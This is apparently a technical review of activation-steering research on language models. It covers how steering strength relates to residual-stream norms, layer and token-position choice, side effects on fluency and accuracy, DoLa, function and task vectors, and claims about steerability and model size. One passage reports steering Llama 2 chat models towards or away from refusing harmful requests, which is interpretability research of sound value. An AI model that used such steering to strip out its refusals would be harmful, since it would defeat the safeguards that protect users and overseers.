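A steering vector of length 10 is half as long as a residual stream vector with a norm of 20 (c = 0.5), but only 0.5% as long as one with a norm of 2,000 (c = 0.005). Adding a vector perpendicular to the stream turns the stream by an angle whose tangent is c, which is about 27 degrees in the first case and 0.3 degrees in the second. Matching the first intervention at a norm of 2,000 would take a vector of length 1,000.

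*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, calibrated its steering vectors against the mean residual norm. Coefficients of 60 in Qwen and 2 in Llama both came to about 14% of that norm, and they produced the same qualitative effects.

The choice of norm matters too, because the first token's norm can inflate a mean over all tokens. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by multiplying the strength by each token's own norm.

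### Coefficients in Llama and Gemma

Raw coefficients are easy to misread. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and Oliveira (2026) used features from sparse autoencoders to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to write with a chosen emotion, such as calmness or amusement. For a set of twelve emotions, the coefficients that worked were between 8 and 14 in Llama and between 200 and 1,200 in Gemma.

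Presa and Oliveira attribute the gap mainly to the autoencoders. Each feature has a decoder vector W, which is the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction. Gemma's autoencoder fixes the length of every decoder vector at 1, while Llama's lets the lengths vary. But their own formula already removes this difference:

added vector = (α / ‖W‖) × W

The decoder vector W is multiplied by α / ‖W‖, so the added vector has length α in both models. The decoder vectors listed for Llama have lengths between 0.87 and 2.14. Even without the division by ‖W‖, that range could account for only a factor of about two, but the coefficients typically differ by a factor of 100.

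The residual norm explains the gap much better. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, measured mean norms of 9.4 in Llama and 403.3 in Gemma for the same two checkpoints, one layer later than the layers that Presa and Oliveira steered. Gemma's stream is therefore about 43 times as long. Dividing the coefficients by these norms gives approximate relative strengths:

| Setting | α in Llama | α in Gemma | Ratio of α | c in Llama | c in Gemma |
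|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value for the twelve emotions | 8 | 800 | 100 | 0.85 | 1.98 |
| Showing emotion through detail instead of naming it | 4.5 | 80 | 18 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Stronger AI-assistant persona | 4 | 300 | 75 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Point where steering that persona breaks the text | 12 | about 600 | about 50 | 1.28 | about 1.49 |

The coefficients differ by factors of 18 to 100, but the relative strengths differ by a factor of at most about 2.4. The relative strengths agree most closely at the point of breakdown, which probably depends least on the particular emotion or style. Part of the remaining difference may arise because Presa and Oliveira tried widely spaced coefficients, such as 4, 8, 12 and 16 in Llama. The norms also come from a different set of prompts, which matters in Gemma because its norms vary a lot between texts.

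Bhandari and Wade ran into the same problem. They left Gemma out of their sentiment experiment because it needed a range of coefficients about ten times as wide as the other models did. Researchers who use the same range for every model could easily conclude that Gemma is hard to steer.

### Choosing a layer

The best layer depends on both the behaviour and the model. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports these best layers for one type of steering vector:

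| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 21 | 16 | 15 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them) | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| Toxicity | 10 | 20 | 21 |

When steering for sentiment at the best layer, the output moved the wrong way in 0% of cases in Qwen, 50% in Llama and 47% in Mistral. Judged on sentiment alone, Qwen would look far easier to steer than Llama, but for sycophancy the rate was 50% in Qwen and 25% in Llama.

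Many studies fix one layer per model. Xenos and colleagues used layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B (47% of the way through the model), layer 21 in Qwen3-8B (58%) and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B (50%). According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), a fixed layer can make steering look unreliable for a concept that could be steered well at another layer. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues warn in *TopoSteer* (2026) that steering at a badly chosen layer can be worse than not steering.

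The usual remedy is to test every layer, but a sweep at constant α also changes the relative strength. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that the mean residual norm grew by a factor of 8.8 across the five layers measured in Llama, compared with 3.1 in GPT-J and 3.7 in Pythia. The GPT-J and Pythia norms were nevertheless 4.8 to 20.1 times larger than Llama's at every layer. At constant α, a vector with a relative strength of 0.5 at the first of these Llama layers has a relative strength of 0.06 at the last. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, as expected, large coefficients did the most damage in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, and later layers generally worked better. Some of the later layers' advantage may come from their weaker relative strength.

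A better procedure is to search layers and relative strengths together. Wu and colleagues chose the best combination on some concepts and scored it on others. In every Qwen3 model they tested this way, the best layer was at about 80% of the model's depth, later than the two-thirds point they had first picked by hand.

Such searches are slow, so several methods try to predict the layer from the activations alone. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* collects 500 difference vectors per concept at each layer, one for every combination of five prompt pairs and 100 questions. It then computes their average pairwise cosine, which is 1 if they all point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. Steering tended to work at layers where this average was high. Nguyen and colleagues argue that agreement between directions is the wrong measure and that the spread of the differences matters more. They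 treat the difference vectors as points and measure the total length of the shortest network that connects them. This length grows in proportion to the size of the activations, so the score tends to favour late layers unless it is corrected for the residual norm.

*Where to Steer* (2026) trains a small predictor that picks a layer for each prompt. If the best layer differs between prompts, a single best layer for a whole model is only an average.

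The available tools sometimes restrict the choice of layer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), a study of models that recover from steering partway through an answer, the sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-27B existed only at layers 10, 22 and 34, so the researchers could not match their target of 60% depth. They tried layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22 because it showed more recovery. For Llama-3.3-70B, the autoencoder came from layer 50, but steering gave clearer results at layer 33. The researchers acknowledge that choosing layers by how well they show the effect can bias the comparison between models.

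### Token positions

Researchers can add a vector at every token, only at the last token of the prompt, or only at the tokens the model generates. Bhandari and Wade found that this choice can completely hide damage from steering. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 0.80 to 0.36 when they steered every position, but stayed flat when they steered only the last position, however large the steering strength α was.

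A multiple-choice test takes a single pass through the model, so last-position steering adds the vector only once and does not change how the model processes the question. When the model writes a long answer, steering adds the vector again at each new token. Bhandari and Wade therefore switched to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing. A test that applies the vector only once provides weak evidence that steering left a model's abilities intact.

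### Finding a usable strength

A small increase in strength can have no effect, a useful effect or a very harmful one. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) predicts that the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the strength α grows, and confirms this in several models. Wu and colleagues instead found a curve that rises, peaks at a low or intermediate relative strength, and then falls.

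The first result measures whether the concept appears in the text at all. The second measures the difference in log-probability between the target and a control, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", which shrinks as strong steering degrades all the model's predictions. Very strong steering must fail because of normalization. As α grows, norm(h + αv) approaches norm(v), so the next part of the model receives almost the same input whatever the prompt was about.

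The curve can also differ between the two directions of one vector. Bhandari and Wade built a vector from verbose and terse answers and used it to change how long four models reasoned. Steering towards verbosity lengthened the reasoning gradually until the output reached the 2,048-token limit. Steering towards brevity shortened it by only 12% to 30%, depending on the model, before the answers abruptly failed.

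Because such curves differ, comparing side effects at the same α is misleading. Bhandari and Wade first find the coefficient α* at which steering reaches a set effect, for example half of the largest usable one, and then calculate

cost = accuracy without steering − accuracy at α*

They use this to compare compressed and uncompressed copies of one model. For sentiment, storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 changed the accuracy lost to steering by about one percentage point. The result for 4-bit weights was inconclusive, and compression alone had already cut Mistral's GSM8K accuracy from 0.545 to 0.365. The method needs more care when comparing model families, because half of the largest effect in one model may be a much bigger change than half of the largest effect in another.

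### Angle and norm

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of the residual stream. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated these two effects in seven Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, steering each model at about 75% of its depth.

They first measured how much the norm varies, as the standard deviation divided by the mean:

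| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.1% |

In Gemma, one value of α therefore gives noticeably different relative strengths from text to text. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that the extra normalization after each of Gemma's parts causes this variation. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-2-2B has the same arrangement and varies much less. On the question set TruthfulQA, *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports variation of at most 13% at any layer it lists for the 2B model, while Aparin and Gaintseva measured 51% for the 9B model.

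They then tested whether the norm encodes the concept. On sentences labelled by sentiment, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 92.5% with the raw activations and 92.4% after scaling them to length 1. A probe given only the norm reached 53.4%, close to chance. The pattern was the same for truthfulness and toxicity, and it held in Gemma despite its variable norms.

This might suggest that steering should turn the stream and keep its length fixed. To test that, Aparin and Gaintseva compared two methods that reach exactly the same direction. Let γ be the target cosine between the steered activation and the steering vector. If the two start out perpendicular, the additive method needs

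α = ‖h‖ × γ / √(1 − γ²)

For γ = 0.7, α is 0.98 times the residual norm, and the stream becomes 1.40 times as long. The "spherical" method rotates the stream to the same angle but keeps its original length, which shrinks everything else in the stream to 71% of its former size.

The methods behaved alike at small angles. At large angles, the spherical method caused a much larger rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, and a much larger drop in MMLU accuracy. In another test at γ = 0.7, making the stream 20% longer without changing its direction lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed steering-task scores by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

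Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector leaves more room for information other than the concept. The architecture points to a more specific mechanism. All seven models normalize the stream before each part, so the part just above the intervention receives the same input at either length. Length can matter only when later parts add their outputs to the stream. Those outputs change the direction of a short stream more than that of a long one, so they can overwrite more of the information in the short stream.

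In another comparison, which used one fixed α for all tokens, rescaling the result to its original length made little difference. The effect of preserving the norm therefore depends on how far the method turns each token. Preserving it is not always damaging, but it is not a reliable safeguard either. The experiments used one layer per model and a single random seed, so the best lengths may differ in other settings.

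### Side effects in Gemma 2

In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it. The targets were mostly harmless concepts from a public list of sparse-autoencoder features. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept, how well it addressed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The table gives changes from the unsteered 2B model on English prompts, for 50 concepts:

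| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in following the instruction | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt tailored to the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR, learned steering at all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| S-PSR, the same method at one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| ReFT-r1, a learned vector at one layer | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
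| Mean difference at one layer | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The mean difference lowered each of the other two scores by almost as much as it raised the concept score. A-PSR expressed concepts more strongly than the prompt, but it lost more than four times as much in following instructions. No steering method on either model beat the prompt on concept expression without causing more side effects overall, across eleven measures that included mathematics, bias and truthfulness.

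On prompts in other languages (Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish), steering with the mean difference still raised the concept score by 0.31, but the fluency loss grew from 0.26 to 0.58. A test that only checks for the target behaviour would not detect this loss of fluency.

Two choices limit how far these results generalize to other steering setups. Yang and colleagues used layer 20 for all single-layer methods in both models, which is 77% of the way through the 2B model but only 48% through the 9B model, so differences between the models may come from the relative depth of the intervention as well as model size. They also chose one strength per method for all concepts, although different concepts need different strengths.

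Xenos and colleagues tuned the steering strength for each concept, but a short prompt still scored higher on AxBench, a test of open-ended concepts. In Gemma-2-9B, the prompt scored 1.03 out of 2 and their best steering method scored 0.84. On truthfulness in the same model, however, steering scored 92.2 out of 100, compared with 71.9 for the prompt and 79.5 for the unsteered model. Steering studies therefore need prompting as a baseline, though steering can do better on some behaviours.

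### Steering a 35-billion-parameter hybrid

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary dense transformers. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 40-layer mixture-of-experts model with three recurrent layers before each attention layer. The main target was autonomy, meaning whether the model acts on a task or asks the user for help. Yap trained a probe on sparse-autoencoder features, converted its weights into a vector in the residual stream, and tested steering with that vector on 50 simulated tasks.

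With the vector at layer 22 and α = 2, requests for help fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per task, and other tool calls, such as web searches, rose from 0.30 to 2.10. At α = 5 the model made no tool calls. The effect of a second vector, for eagerness to use tools, reversed direction as α increased. The share of tasks without any tool call was 38% before steering, 58% at α = 2 and 26% at α = 3, so a researcher who stopped at α = 2 would have concluded that the vector had failed.

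The α values aren't comparable even within this model, because the autonomy vector has length 10.6 and the tool-use vector 23.8. Yap also gives the tool-use intervention at α = 3 as 12.8 times the stream's "RMS norm". If that is the root mean square of the stream's 2,048 coordinates, the relative strength is 12.8 / √2,048, or about 0.28. If it is the stream's length, the relative strength is 12.8, far beyond the point where Llama and Gemma broke down. The first reading is more plausible, but the two differ by a factor of about 45, so a paper should state the unit clearly.

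The effect of steering depended heavily on which token positions were steered. For autonomy at α = 2, steering every position raised the number of tool calls by 1.01 standard deviations, and steering only the prompt raised it by 0.61. Steering only the generated tokens had no detectable effect. Yap concludes that the choice between asking and acting is set while the model processes the prompt, and that the recurrent layers carry it forward.

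The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Attention layers also store keys and values from the unsteered prompt, and Yap did not test a model without recurrent layers. The result may also depend on the behaviour being steered, since a writing style can change with each new token, whereas the choice between asking and acting may happen once.

### Spreading the vector over several layers

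Kimi K3's attention residuals give each layer a weighted mixture of earlier layers' outputs. *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (Zhao, 2026) applies this idea to steering ordinary residual streams. The method divides a steering vector's strength s across successive layers as w₁s, w₂s and so on, with weights that sum to 1, instead of adding the vector at full strength at one layer.

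Zhao tested it on two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and the hybrid Qwen3.5-0.8B, with a vector for a concise style. In the hybrid, single-layer steering shortened answers by about 19 characters on average, and spreading the same total strength across layers shortened them by about 19 more. Single-layer steering had no significant effect on length in Qwen3-0.6B. The useful range of s was about 0.3 to 1.0. In a sweep on the hybrid, the average answer fell from 209 characters at s = 0.1 to 42 at s = 1.5.

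Spreading the steering across layers also brought the final layer closer to the target concept, but this is weaker evidence. After steering at layer 12 alone, the cosine between the change in the residual stream and the added vector fell from 0.62 at that layer to 0.18 at layer 23. A vector added later has fewer layers in which to fade, so spreading would raise the final reading even if the model didn't use the vector. The main comparison used untrained weights, so its gain in brevity can't come from learning where to steer, and a simple even spread might do as well.

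Other researchers use a different vector at each layer. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) computes a mean difference for every layer and predicts from the prompt which layers to use and how many. Its benchmark for three-layer steering is a search over all 4,960 ways to choose three layers from 32. A 93-layer model such as Kimi K3 would have 129,766 combinations, even before steering strength is varied.

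## The same tests repeated on many model families

Researchers usually tune and test a new steering method on a few models. Because they can choose among many layers, strengths and token positions, the method can work on those models and fail on others. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) checked this by rerunning three well-known methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with about 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

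### DoLa and the gradual build-up of knowledge

DoLa, a method from Chuang and colleagues for making answers more factual, doesn't add a vector. It compares the last layer with an earlier one, both read with the logit lens. From a set of candidate layers, it picks the one whose next-token probabilities differ most from the final ones. It then scores each plausible token x by

score(x) = log(q_final(x) / q_early(x))

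Suppose a model is asked to name the capital of Australia. The final layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.4, while an early layer gives them 0.25 and 0.04. Sydney's probability has doubled and Canberra's has grown tenfold, so DoLa selects Canberra. The method assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually over the layers, so that the probability of a correct answer grows more in late layers than that of a merely plausible one.

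Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on ten models. The MC1 score on TruthfulQA is the share of questions where the model gives the one correct answer a higher probability than any wrong one. FACTOR tests whether a model gives the factual continuation of a news text a higher probability than false ones.

| Model | MC1 without DoLa | MC1 with DoLa | FACTOR without DoLa | FACTOR with DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
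| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 58% | 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 76% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 76% | 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 69% | 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 | 83% | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 | 82% | 82% |

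Only Llama 1, the family that Chuang and colleagues had used, gained on both tests. The scores are each model's best over several settings, chosen using the test questions themselves, so they overstate the method's benefit. Differences of two points mean little. Elsewhere in the paper, Qwen 2 7B rises from 0.355 to 0.373 instead of falling, though the loss in Qwen 2 72B appears in both sets of results.

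A scoring error also made DoLa look better than it was. Chuang and colleagues added up the raw scores of an answer's tokens without first turning them into probabilities. The raw scores were positive, so longer answers got higher totals, and the correct answer is sometimes the longest. Da Silva and colleagues produced the same kind of gain without contrasting layers, by adding a constant to every score. This raised Llama 1's MC1 from 0.26 to 0.32, the same increase as DoLa gave. On MC2, a related score that allows several correct answers, OLMo 7B rose from 0.40 to 0.61 with the faulty calculation but stayed at 0.40 with the correct one.

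To find out why DoLa fails, Da Silva and colleagues followed the correct and incorrect answer tokens through the layers with the logit lens. Both had low probabilities through most of the network and then rose sharply at the same layer. This undermines DoLa's assumption, because the gap between the scores of two answers a and b is

score(a) − score(b) = log(q_final(a) / q_final(b)) − log(q_early(a) / q_early(b))

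If the early layer assigns both answers about the same probability, the last term is close to zero and DoLa ranks the answers as the model would without it. If the early probabilities differ for an unrelated reason, the term only adds noise. In OLMo, the late rise was already present after 100 billion training tokens, and a second stage of pretraining on better data did not change it.

This evidence covers only information in a format that the output matrix can decode. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained a small nonlinear network at each layer of Gemma-2-2B to recover the model's next word in sequences such as the days of the week. The network was over 90% accurate at layer 5, while the logit lens found nothing before layer 18. The network may work out some answers itself, so its accuracy doesn't prove that the model already represents them at layer 5. Still,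 knowledge could build up gradually in a form that the logit lens misses, and DoLa could not use it in that form.

### Function vectors and task vectors

The other two methods start from prompts that contain examples of a task. Given "hot, cold; big, small" and a new word, for instance, the model gives the new word's opposite. Both methods compress the examples into a vector and insert that vector into a prompt without examples.

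A function vector is a sum of attention-head outputs. Researchers average each head's output over many prompts, each with ten examples. To find the heads that matter, they scramble the example pairs, insert one head's average output from the intact prompts, and measure how much this restores the correct answer. They sum the averages of the top n heads and add the result, multiplied by a strength λ, to the residual stream at one layer. A task vector is the whole residual stream at one layer, taken from a prompt with five examples. It replaces the residual stream at that layer in a new prompt, so the only setting to choose is the layer.

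Da Silva and colleagues tested eleven tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They divided the accuracy with the vector by the model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table gives the share of model-task pairs that reached each level:

| Method | At least 50% of five-example accuracy | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
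| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even the middle row overstates the method's success, because it gives the highest score from a search on the same 50 test words. The search tried eight numbers of heads, eight strengths and every layer, which makes 2,048 combinations in a 32-layer model. Still, in almost a quarter of cases, none recovered even half of the five-example accuracy.

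The function vector method assumes that a few attention heads carry the information about a task. This held for GPT-J, the model studied most closely when the method was developed, on the capital cities task, where two of its 448 heads were enough to nearly reach its best accuracy. In Mistral-7B v0.3, the vector had no effect until it included 128 of 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Translating from English into another language also took more heads than translating into English.

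On average, function vectors worked better in post-trained models than in their base versions, while task vectors worked worse. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters. Function vectors worked especially poorly in Gemma 2 27B, which was not tested with task vectors.

Da Silva and colleagues looked for an architectural cause by comparing the models' number of layers and heads, hidden width, attention type, vocabulary and context length, but found no pattern. The models also differ in training data and methods, which could easily hide an architectural effect.

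Gemma 2 9B stood out because the logit lens assigns a probability of nearly 1 to a single token in its early layers. Da Silva and colleagues point out that Google trained this model to imitate a larger one. Gemma also uses the same embedding table for input and output, so the confident early reading may just be the input token. Billa's results for the smaller Gemma-2-2B fit this explanation, since the lens never ranked the correct answer first in that model's early layers.

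### How steerability can seem to grow with size

Wu and colleagues, who audited 17 models from five families and found the inverted-U curve described earlier, show that a careless procedure can produce a trend across model sizes. They built vectors for concepts such as Paris and added them to five Qwen3 base models. In the careless version, they used the raw mean difference with a fixed coefficient and layer, and recorded the probability of the concept's first token. The effect grew with every increase in size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as an ability that emerges with scale would.

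Three choices contributed to this result. One was scaling the added vector in raw units. This made the intervention stronger in some models than in others, because the vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the residual norm, with no consistent relation to model size.

The choice of readout can change how two models rank, because probabilities and log-probabilities measure change differently. Suppose steering raises a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 in a small model and from 0.1 to 0.5 in a large one. The large model has the bigger increase in probability, but the small model has the bigger increase in log-probability because its probability rose tenfold rather than fivefold. Wu and colleagues therefore prefer the log-probability contrast between a target and a control.

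The third choice is the operating point. At two-thirds of the depth and a relative strength of 1, the share of concepts that passed all the controls jumped about from model to model. To pass, a concept's vector had to favour the target, the control's vector had to do the reverse, and random vectors had to do neither. Held-out selection, where the layer and strength come from other concepts, gave steadier rates:

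| Qwen3 model | Pass rate, fixed operating point | Pass rate, held-out selection | Average effect, held-out selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

The held-out tests also used a larger set of 24 concepts, so the two pass rates aren't comparable line by line. The slope of the average effect was +0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Over the full range of sizes, about 4.5 doublings, this slope gives a rise of 1.4, much less than the drop from 17.2 to 6.9 between neighbouring models.

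Even this interval makes the result look more precise than it is, because it reflects variation between concepts but treats the five models as fixed. An ordinary regression through the five averages in the table gives an interval of roughly −3.7 to +4.3. The audit therefore shows no sign of a trend, but it can't rule out a large one in either direction.

Wu and colleagues ran a further experiment to separate the causes. They kept the log-probability contrast throughout and tested all four combinations of raw or relative strength with a fixed or held-out operating point. None showed a significant trend. The slope was +0.22 (−0.02 to +0.62) with raw strength and a fixed point, and +0.31 (−2.87 to +4.05) with relative strength and a held-out point.

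Wu and colleagues conclude that correcting any one of the three choices removes the trend. The experiment supports this only for the readout, because no combination corrected another choice while keeping the first-token probability. The result with only the readout corrected is also very close to significance. The second interval is about eight times as wide as in the main analysis. They attribute this to using three test prompts per concept instead of six, but halving the prompts would normally widen an interval by at most about 40%.

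The measured effect also differs from useful steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, at about 80% of the depth, a Paris vector with a relative strength of 0.2 moved a short story to a Parisian street. At 0.35, the model only repeated "Paris" and "France". The main search covered strengths from 0.25 to 4, so some of its best operating points may produce no readable text.

The rest of the audit is too uneven to test the effect of model size. It covers few sizes in any family except Qwen3, and the search was coarser for models with 24 billion or more parameters. The effects in these larger models were all significant, from 4.5 in Llama-3.1-70B to 22.9 in Gemma-2-27B. Effects in Qwen3-32B were similar with 8-bit and 16-bit weights (4.9 and 4.3), so compression probably didn't distort the results much. The Qwen models were base models, while the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models were instruction-tuned, so differences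 between Qwen and these families could also come from tuning.

### Maps, number neurons and language neurons

The same audit retested three other well-known findings, of which the geographic map was the most consistent. Linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of 45 cities in all 17 models, with R² between 0.43 and 0.68, while probes on shuffled coordinates scored near zero. Model size made little difference. R² was 0.53 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude in Qwen3-0.6B, and 0.58 and 0.45 in Qwen2.5-72B.

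This agreement is weaker evidence about the models than it seems, because Barenholtz got scores in the same range from simple word vectors, though on a different set of places. The map may recur because all these models learned from similar text, however they are organised internally.

To look for number neurons, Wu and colleagues recorded single coordinates inside the feed-forward parts while the models read "The number is n", with n from 1 to 40. Every model had neurons that tracked the number closely. Some responded more strongly as the number grew, while others had a bell-shaped response that peaked at a middle value, like the number neurons found in animal brains.

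Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with the number found no bell-shaped ones, because a curve that rises and then falls has a low linear correlation. Ranking them instead by how well a quadratic curve fit found bell-shaped neurons in every model. They made up 13% to 43% of the 30 top-ranked neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models and at most 10% in Qwen.

In the first three families, the bell-shaped neurons also tended to respond similarly to "17" and "seventeen", so they seem to encode more than a particular token. The match was weaker in most Qwen models. Being base models may not explain the difference, because Wu and colleagues also class Phi-4 as a base model, and it behaved like the other families.

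To test for language neurons, Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they affected the loss on Chinese or English sentences, then set the top ones to zero. Zeroing the Chinese neurons hurt performance on Chinese more than on English in all 17 models, but zeroing the English neurons hurt performance on English significantly more in only five.

The apparent difference between Chinese, which seems to have neurons of its own, and English, which seems to be spread through the network, depends on how researchers pick the neurons. When Wu and colleagues instead ranked neurons in nine of the models by how strongly they responded to each language, the effect was significant in seven models for Chinese and in seven for English. Every model contains some neurons that matter more for one language than the other.

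### Steering between English and Chinese

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested whether a single direction can change the language a model writes in. The study covers seven models from four families: Qwen3.5, Llama 3, Gemma 4 and IBM's Granite 4.1. At each layer, Srivastav ran a principal component analysis on thousands of parallel English and Chinese sentences and chose the component that best separated the languages. The intervention is

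h′ = h + αΔd

Here d is the chosen direction, with length 1, and Δ is the average distance between the two languages' activations along d. Setting α to 1 moves the average English activation to the same position along d as the average Chinese activation.

The effect recurred in all four families. Srivastav swept the full depth of six models and, in the four largest of these, found settings for both directions that put the output entirely in the target language. In Qwen3.5-2B, steering at layer 18 with α = 5 made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of equal length. In the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, Srivastav tested only selected layers, and steering towards Chinese was weaker.

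The best layers for steering differed between models. Steering towards Chinese worked best in layers 17 to 23 of Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, and in the later layers of Granite-4.1-8B, but in the early and middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B. The best layers also depended on the language pair. In Qwen3.5-2B, steering from English to Spanish worked in two separate regions, layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21.

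Srivastav also counted how often steering succeeded over all the layers and strengths tested. An output counted as a success if at least 80% of it was in the target language and it wasn't too repetitive:

| Model | Success towards Chinese | Success towards English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 28.8% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.7% | 36.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 11.1% | 46.4% |
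| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.6% | 82.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.9% | 34.5% |

The rates don't show which model is easiest to steer, because they depend on the range of α and the same α gives different relative strengths in different models. The advantage for English within each model is more informative. English also had an advantage over Spanish in the two models tested, but neither Chinese nor Spanish had a consistent advantage over the other.

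Part of this advantage may come from a tendency to fall back on English when something disturbs the model. Random vectors also pushed some of the larger Qwen models towards English. In Qwen3.5-2B, removing the language direction at the last layer cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%, although nothing in the intervention pointed towards English.

Strong steering in late layers made the text break down in every full-depth sweep, with a median onset at about 75% of the model's depth. This is compatible with the audit, where every Qwen3 model did best at about 80%, because the audit measured the probabilities of chosen words and did not check whether the model could still write coherent text.

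Checking only whether a model uses the target language is a poor way to measure steering, because the model can switch languages while its answers get worse. On 200 school science questions, moderate steering made Qwen3.5-2B reason in Chinese 98% of the time but lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 80.5%, mostly because it formatted answers badly. Under strong steering, the model produced Chinese every time but gave no valid answers.

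### The dispute over model size

Before the audit, the main evidence on size pointed to a decline. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered the 7B, 13B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2 towards or away from refusing harmful requests. The largest change in the models' answers shrank with size, and they fitted it with

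y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B and 0.08 for the 70B. Nearly all of the decline therefore lies between the two smaller models. A curve with three free constants can pass through almost any three falling points, so the good fit says little. If y is a change in probability, the formula also gives impossible values above 1 for models smaller than about 2.3 billion parameters.

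Ali and colleagues suggest that the vector has less effect in larger models because more computation follows it. Another possible explanation is that the vector was weaker relative to the residual norm in the larger models, because they scaled each vector to the average length of the differences it came from instead of to that norm.

Another 2025 study co-written by Ali makes this more plausible. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) tested a range of raw strengths in Llama 3 8B and 70B. Steering reached the same peak effect in both models, but it helped only between 0 and +2 in the 8B model, compared with 0 to +6 in the 70B model, as if the curve were stretched sideways. If the stretch is threefold, a strength of 1 in the 70B model corresponds to one-third in the 8B model, so comparing both at 1 makes the larger model look harder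 to steer.

Hao and colleagues did not report residual norms, so the cause of the stretch is unconfirmed. The equal peaks also appeared only on multiple-choice questions like those used to build the vectors. On new questions in a different format, steering had no clear effect at either size.

They also conclude that larger models resist damage better, because the 70B model's text stayed coherent at higher strengths. Their results on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, suggest the opposite. At a strength of +2, with vectors built from 89 examples, the score rose by 3.7% in the 8B model and fell by 8.4% in the 70B model.

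*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) gives evidence that steering also becomes less effective with size in another family, OLMo. It compares models from 7B to 32B on 16 combinations of dataset and method, using a score that combines success with the coherence and diversity of the text. The smaller model did significantly better in eight combinations and the larger in two. The average also fell with size when the score counted success alone, so the decline doesn't come only from less diverse or less coherent text.

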